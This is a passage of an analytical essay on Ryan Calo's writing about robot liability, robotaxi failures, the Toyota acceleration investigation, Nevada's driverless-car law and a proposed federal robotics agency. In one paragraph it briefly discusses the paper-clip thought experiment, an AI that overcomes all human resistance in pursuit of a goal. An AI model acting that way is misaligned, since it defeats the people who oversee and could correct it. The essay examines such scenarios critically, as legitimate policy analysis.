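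Jack Balkin of Yale agrees with Calo that emergence is a better word than autonomy, but he thinks unforeseeable harm can come from more than learning algorithms. A robot's behavior may depend on hardware, an operating system, applications and constant updates, all from different people. A harm could then be foreseeable to someone, but not to the company the victim can sue. He also expects defendants to take credit for whatever their machines do well and blame emergence for the rest. The hybrid's maker, for example, would presumably attribute the fuel savings to good engineering and the overnight charging to emergent behavior.

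Evelyn McDonald, a reader in Florida, wrote to the magazine about the essay. In their exchange, Calo agrees that nobody can know how people will use AI in the years to come. He is more skeptical of the paper-clip problem, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues the single goal of making paper clips and overcomes all human resistance. He finds it strange that a system could be so limited and so versatile at once. The hybrid car in his own example also pursues a goal rather blindly, but it needs no special powers to do harm, because it can do so by running its engine in a closed garage.

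### The Cruise dragging and other real cases

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi rolled another 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. Zipper (2026) writes in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that a human driver in its place would probably have stopped. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened, and GM closed the company in December 2024.

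The sequence was unusual, and Cruise's engineers may never have tested for it. But the harm was familiar, since cars have always been able to run over and drag people who fall in front of them. At most, it was an unforeseen instance of a foreseen kind of harm. The car's response wasn't new either. It pulled over, which is usually sensible after a collision, but someone was trapped underneath.

Other robotaxi failures in Zipper's article look similar. Self-driving cars have driven into flood water and through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn, and Waymo issued a recall because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which these cars crash or disengage are routine for humans. On this evidence, driverless cars have mostly failed by handling ordinary situations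 badly, and Calo trusts courts to deal with that sort of failure.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. This was a less familiar kind of problem, since a single confused driver could not have caused it. If a patient had died in an ambulance stuck behind the cars, the lawyers might have had a real argument about whether the company should have anticipated this kind of harm. The company would still have struggled in that argument, because anyone who builds a fleet of cars that stop when the software has low confidence can ask what would happen if they all stopped at once.

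The real examples in Calo's essay involve neither cars nor physical injury. They include a Twitter bot that threatened a fashion show in Amsterdam, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was denying the Holocaust within hours of its release, and the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms sent the stock market plunging within minutes. The flash crash fits his category best because the damage came from programs reacting to one another, so the people behind any one program had little chance of predicting it. In the 2015 article, he expects robots to surprise everyone involved "particularly as emergent systems interact with one another". The garage example involves only one machine, which may be why the harm looks so foreseeable on inspection.

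### Calo's remedies

In 2015 Calo suggests that courts may need a test other than foreseeability. He would look to environmental and financial regulation, where regulators try to keep risk tolerable whether or not anyone could have predicted a particular accident. By 2018 he thinks lawyers may have to "jettison" foreseeability as a limit on liability, but he does not say what rule should replace it.

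The mink opinion offers a possible rule, although Calo does not use it this way. The judges limited strict liability to harm that falls within the activity's extraordinary risk. If the extraordinary risk of a machine that experiments on its own is that it will find methods nobody thought of, a surprising injury falls within that risk, and the company is liable for it as a blaster is for flying rock. A court would first have to classify adaptive machines with explosives, which would be hard to justify for a car that is safer than a human driver. Balkin also warns that strict liability may stifle innovation in a young field.

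Calo advises designers to test more before release, without giving up on emergence. He suggests testing in places like the University of Michigan's mock city and in computer simulations, but concedes that nobody can fully predict what software will do. A simulation contains only what its designers put into it, so a simulated city made for testing collisions will not contain a bedroom above a garage. The choice of goal also matters, since the hybrid in the garage simply minimizes a cost or maximizes a reward. *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, a 2025 paper on autonomous vehicles by Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, starts from the conflict between safety and efficiency and discusses the limitations of such systems.

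Outside testers could find some of the dangers that companies fail to foresee. Calo wants companies and regulators to support researchers who throw "curveballs" at machines already in use. He compares this to the bounties that software firms pay for reports of security flaws, and says companies should at least promise in their terms of service not to sue over safety research. For example, a tester who had read about the Volt might well try leaving the hybrid in a garage overnight.

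He also wants companies to use their permanent connection to their products for monitoring, and hopes machines will one day check with a human before acting on an unexpected opportunity. The human check would save the family only if the software treated the overnight charging as unusual and someone was awake to reply. Monitoring could be more effective, and it would also change the lawsuit. Preston Mill learned about the mink from a ranch manager, but a carmaker could learn from its own servers that engines were starting in parked cars. If it had those records a week before the deaths, its lawyers could not credibly claim in court that nobody foresaw the danger.

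## Regulators' expertise, and driverless cars as a test case for AI

Regulators can make little use of a carmaker's server records without staff who can interpret them. Calo has argued since 2014 that American government lacks such people, and his Brookings paper relies heavily on two episodes. NHTSA could not tell whether software was making Toyotas accelerate, and Nevada's legislators got the definition wrong when they wrote the country's first driverless car law.

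### Toyota, NASA and the Oklahoma jury

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some experts also suspected the electronics. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between pedal and throttle with sensors, a computer and a motor, so a software fault could in principle open the throttle. Congress asked for an investigation. By Calo's account, NHTSA lacked the expertise to untangle the software from the hardware and struggled until it thought of asking NASA. In *Why We Need a Federal Agency on Robotics*, a short version of his proposal written for Scientific American, Calo points out that NASA can interrupt its own work for such requests only so often.

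Ray LaHood, then transportation secretary, announced the result in February 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said in the U.S. Department of Transportation's press release. Calo accepts this reading, writing that NASA "was able to clear Toyota's software".

The engineers were more careful. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes a search through more than 280,000 lines of code, mostly for the 2005 Camry, that found no way for the software to open the throttle without the driver's input. The pattern of complaints was also evidence against an electronic cause. Drivers sent NHTSA 3,054 reports of unintended acceleration in Toyotas between 2000 and 2010, and the number of reports rose with publicity but did not rise across Toyota's models when the electronic throttle was introduced.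 The team concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers reported. But it added that its failure to find proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur".

The team could still imagine two ways for it to occur without leaving a fault code:

- Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the accelerator. In a pedal from one complaint vehicle, the engineers found that a "tin whisker", a hair of metal growing off a plated surface, had already caused one such fault.
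- The main processor could malfunction and open the throttle without the monitoring system noticing. The engineers found no sign of this with the tools they had.

Toyota wrote its code to its own standard, so the team needed special software and manual inspection to check it. The cars also did not record what the software was doing just before an incident.

In October 2013 a jury in Oklahoma City heard a case about a crash in the model that NASA had studied. Jean Bookout, who was 76, had been driving a 2005 Camry in 2007 when it sped out of control and hit an embankment. She was severely injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Michael Barr, a software expert testifying for the plaintiffs, had examined the source code and told the jury that several faults in it could have caused the crash. The jury awarded $3 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration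 lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could add punitive damages. Toyota had won three earlier trials, but the plaintiffs in those trials had not alleged the defect that Barr described.

In Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says that his team found the undetected malfunction in the main processor that NASA had looked for and missed. The jury's verdict is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because Oklahoma requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree, they had to decide what probably happened in one crash, and the settlement ended the examination of Toyota's software in that case. Still, the verdict makes Toyota an awkward example for Calo, whose paper a year later doesn't mention the verdict. The government brought in its best engineers, but they did not settle the question, and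 an expert paid by one side in a lawsuit kept reading the code and reached a different answer. Abraham and Rabin might find the case awkward too, since a jury did reach a decision about software, although it did not have to compare two trained systems.

Lack of expertise may not have been NHTSA's main difficulty either. As the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* explains, the agency does not see it as its job to make manufacturers prove that their electronics are safe. It looks for defects that it can show to be an unreasonable risk, which requires evidence of a substantial number of past or likely failures. NHTSA had also borrowed engineers long before the Toyota investigation. In the 1980s, when owners of the Audi 5000 were reporting sudden acceleration at about twenty times the average rate, it called in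 the Transportation Systems Center, another part of the Department of Transportation. The center's investigators blamed drivers for pressing the wrong pedal.

### Nevada's definition

In 2011, Nevada's legislators defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to enable a machine "to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.020*, 2011). Calo told a reporter that it was the first definition of AI he had seen in a state statute, and that it was embarrassing that the legislators had to strike it out (Stanford CIS, *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!*).

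Nevada's definition of an autonomous vehicle was somewhat better than Calo makes it sound. In the Brookings paper he says it covered "any substitution of artificial intelligence for a human operator", which would include antilock brakes. But the bill's text, in *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, required the car to use AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without active human intervention. That excludes antilock brakes, which don't drive the car, but arguably includes a Lexus while it steers itself into a parking space. Calo (2011) raised that problem in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* in April, before the bill passed.

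Calo's account of how Nevada fixed the problem also differs from the record. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted before the legislature did. Its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), in force from March of that year, excludes parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar aids from the definition. It requires a bond of one to three million dollars, and only from companies testing autonomous vehicles, whereas Calo says carmakers faced a $10 million bond. The legislature added almost the same list of exclusions to the statute in June 2013, whereas he says Nevada had to repeal the law within a year.

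The legislature made a mistake, but the knowledge it needed was available. Calo had published a warning on a Stanford website while the bill was pending, and he later helped with the rewrite. An official body might have brought the warning to legislators' attention more effectively than a blog post, but it could not have made them prefer the warning to a definition supplied by Google, whose cars they hoped to attract.

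### The Federal Robotics Commission

Calo pictures the body as small, at least at first, with a handful of engineers and computer scientists working beside experts in law and policy. It would pay decent salaries to attract people who would otherwise stay in industry or at a university. Its staff would advise the Department of Transportation on driverless cars, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on high-speed trading, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on surgical robots and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on drones. They would also help state and local lawmakers, direct money to basic research, and bring companies, academics and officials together.

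They would help the courts by filing friend-of-the-court briefs in cases about complicated software and hardware. Such a brief normally goes to the judge, so it could help with a question like whether foreseeability should limit liability for a learning system, but it would not have helped the Oklahoma jurors decide whether to believe Barr.

The commission would make no rules in its first version. Calo thought in 2014 that rules for robots in general would be premature, and he compared the commission to NASA or the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, neither of which regulates an industry.

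Calo wants one commission because he thinks different robots raise the same few problems. They can injure people in ways ordinary software cannot, they behave in ways their operators did not expect, and people respond to them as if they were alive. Yet each agency learns about its own machines separately. Drones rarely come up when officials discuss driverless cars, although both raise worries about safety and privacy. Calo also faults agencies for being slow. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years on radios that choose their own frequency, and the SEC still had no answer to the flash crash four years later. He reports that some people think the FDA, by contrast, approved robotic surgery too fast, by treating it like ordinary keyhole surgery.

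Calo argued for specialists in how people react to robots because he predicted that driverless cars may greatly reduce road deaths but still cause a few accidents that no human driver would. In his example, a robot may be better than any person at avoiding a shopping cart or a stroller, but go wrong when it meets both at once. A person would hit the cart without hesitating. Calo feared that a single headline, "Robot Car Kills Baby To Avoid Groceries", might make Americans give up on the technology, and that deaths would then go back up. The scene resembles the trolley problem he later made fun of, except that his car fails to recognize what matters rather than weighing lives.

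That headline has not appeared, but the 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian came close. GM closed Cruise about fourteen months later, while its competitor Waymo kept expanding. On this limited evidence, a strange accident can put a company out of business without stopping the technology, particularly if regulators think the company has not been honest with them.

### Objections to the commission

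When Calo proposed a new agency in public, the usual response was "We need another federal agency? Really?" He grants that agencies can be inefficient and that the industries they oversee can capture them, but he regards this as an argument about government in general. He argues that the United States created agencies for radio, railways and aviation, and that it would be odd to stop now.

Calo finds it harder to answer the suggestion that existing bodies could do the work. He concedes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office or the Congressional Research Service could in theory hold the expertise. But he argues that dividing it among them would make less sense as robots became more important, and that the country would then want "the kernel of an agency" that could one day regulate the technology in earnest.

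That answer concedes some ground to another critic. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a short response in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, predicts that commissioners would seek bigger budgets and more power whatever Calo intended, and would do for robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done for nuclear power. Calo says clearly that he doesn't want an enforcement agency in 2014, but he doesn't promise that the commission would never become one, and the phrase about a kernel suggests he wouldn't mind if it did. So he and *Reason* mostly disagree about whether a robot regulator would be bad.

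Cory Doctorow, the science fiction writer, doubts that there is anything distinct for such an agency to study. He could not think of a legal principle for robots that wouldn't be just as useful for computers. Calo replies that robots act on the world physically, "or at least directly", and that the law treats physical injury differently. If Word freezes and destroys an important document, the document's owner generally can't sue Microsoft, because tort law has a rule against recovering purely economic losses, but that rule doesn't protect the maker of a machine that breaks someone's leg.

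This reply works well for cars and surgical robots, but less well for trading software, which Calo also wants the commission to cover and which doesn't physically injure people. There, the reply relies heavily on the qualifier "or at least directly." Calo's fallback argument is that even if robots are only computers, computers now act on the world without human intervention and few civilian officials understand them. That may be the stronger argument, but it supports an agency for complex software at least as well as one for robots.

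### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

Congress has not set up the commission, and driverless cars have spread under the supervision of NHTSA and the states. Many of the recent problems were obvious to bystanders. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a Waymo that reportedly drove over an exploding firework in San Francisco on July 4. Its two passengers escaped unhurt. In Austin, as many as five Waymos got in the way of police and emergency crews responding to a shooting.

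Calo's diagnosis has a weakness, at least for traffic offenses, where the states have mainly lacked legal powers. A police officer can see that a car is blocking an ambulance or running a red light without understanding a neural network, but needs someone to hold responsible. California's authorities have been able to cite manufacturers since July 2026, and in November the state restricted Waymo's use of freeways. A state can take either kind of measure based on what the cars do, without finding the fault in the software.

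Federal work is closer to what Calo had in mind. NHTSA has opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab and granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no steering wheel. To decide on an exemption, officials must judge whether a safety standard written for cars with drivers still serves a purpose in a car without one, and vehicle engineers can do much of that. Finding out why a trained system misread a street would be harder than NASA's review of Toyota's code, because NASA's engineers could follow the code instruction by instruction, whereas nobody writes the equivalent instructions in a neural network.

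Even an agency that understands a danger may not act on it. In the announcement that supposedly cleared Toyota's software, the Department of Transportation also said NHTSA was considering a rule to standardize keyless ignition. NHTSA proposed the rule later that year to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning, then postponed it three times, and having more engineers would not have helped much with those delays.

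Calo still thinks the government lacks expertise. In March 2026 he told UW News that the country needs "truly top-notch expertise within government", along with protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers, who often receive legal threats when they ask for data. He also opposed federal attempts to stop states from passing their own AI laws, arguing that states can try different rules and everyone can learn from the results. He gave the same reason in 2019 for not letting a national compensation fund override state law on driverless cars.

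### From cars to other uses of AI

Calo argues that the difficulty of comparing algorithms must extend beyond cars, and his point applies to agencies as much as to juries. In *Commuting to Mars* he has in mind drones, delivery carts, surgical robots and household robots, which draw on the same advances in sensors and machine learning. If a government treated driverless cars as a special case, it would face the same problem again with other robots.

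He also thinks the car was never inevitable. In the 1990s the Department of Transportation expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails built into the highway, and it paid for an ambitious demonstration in California in 1997. If that system had been adopted, comparing manufacturers' algorithms would make little sense, because so much would depend on whoever ran the highway. Instead, engineers put better sensors and learning software into individual vehicles. Even then, Calo writes, they did not have to choose the traditional car. He traces that choice to decades of promotion by the car industry and to the decline of public transport, which some people also blame on the industry.

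This is the background to *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, a comment that Calo and Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, published in Nature in 2016. The comment is the source of his political objection to the trolley problem, which is that a philosopher who asks whom the car should hit has already accepted the car and stopped asking about public transport. Nearly half of Waymo's driverless miles in California last summer had no rider aboard, which gives the objection some support. A city could reasonably ask whether it wants that traffic or more buses. But robotaxis are shared, unlike traditional private cars, and they might bring people to a train station as easily as keep them away from it.

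### The 2025 book

*Law and Technology* turns these arguments into a method. Calo defines technology as physical or digital things that people make to change what humans can do, and describes three ways it confuses lawyers.

First, technology seems inevitable. Calo opens with the Amish, who decide whether a new device suits their community before they accept it, to suggest that other people could decide too. He told Hendrix that policymakers also fixate on whatever version of a technology the market offers. Nevada's legislators had Google's car in mind. When Calo first testified to the Senate about police drones, a small quadcopter that could fly for fifteen minutes sat on the table throughout the hearing, though the senators were really concerned about surveillance from the air. By 2026 he had seen a police drone with radar and night vision that could stay up for an hour.

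Second, technology hides the people who made the decisions. In Future Knowledge's *Law and Technology*, a podcast interview about the book, Calo calls this a "shell game" and uses the Uber death in Arizona as his example. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had looked away from the road. But Uber had built its system on a Volvo with automatic collision avoidance and had switched that feature off to test its own. Uber could take as long as it wanted over that decision, while the operator made a momentary mistake after a long time in a car that drove itself. Calo is more critical here of the courts' habit of finding a human operator to blame than he was in 2018, when he mentioned it mainly as a complication.

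The third source of confusion is the belief that technology is too complicated, or moves too fast, to regulate. Calo calls this a myth. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, accepts that complexity and speed are real difficulties but notes that they have not stopped the European Union from regulating, as Calo acknowledges. The EU's rules have had trouble with general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, but Wu thinks they have brought some order.

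As a remedy, Calo proposes four steps: define the technology and what is new about it, work out whom it will affect and how, state the values behind the legal analysis, and then choose an intervention. He also wants more technology assessment in government. Congress had an office for this from the 1970s until it cut off the funding in 1995. The office's experts advised on new technology but made no rules. Calo had already mentioned the office in a footnote to the 2014 paper as a possible alternative to his proposed commission.

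In the podcast Calo applies the method to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of steps and then act, for instance by buying a book or trading a stock. He thinks their makers' liability should depend partly on whether anyone can say what a reasonable agent does, and also on what agents are good for. He sees a case for negligence instead of strict liability if developers agree on sound precautions and the agents spare people tedious forms and phone calls, but less reason for leniency if agents mostly replace paid workers and concentrate wealth. This gives designers an incentive that his 2018 essay lacks. But it will be hard to agree on precautions for software that is sold on its ability to choose its own steps toward a goal.

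Reviewers like the method's clarity but question what it leaves out. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, finds that it relies heavily on affordances and would like more from the feminist and political-economy perspectives that Calo mentions. Daniel Gervais, in Jotwell in May 2026, admires the book but suggests that readers may want more on power and inequality. The criticism fits the Nevada story. A legislative aide who followed all four steps in 2011 would probably have noticed the self-parking Lexus, but Google would still have been the company lobbying for the bill, and the luxury carmakers would not have heard about it.
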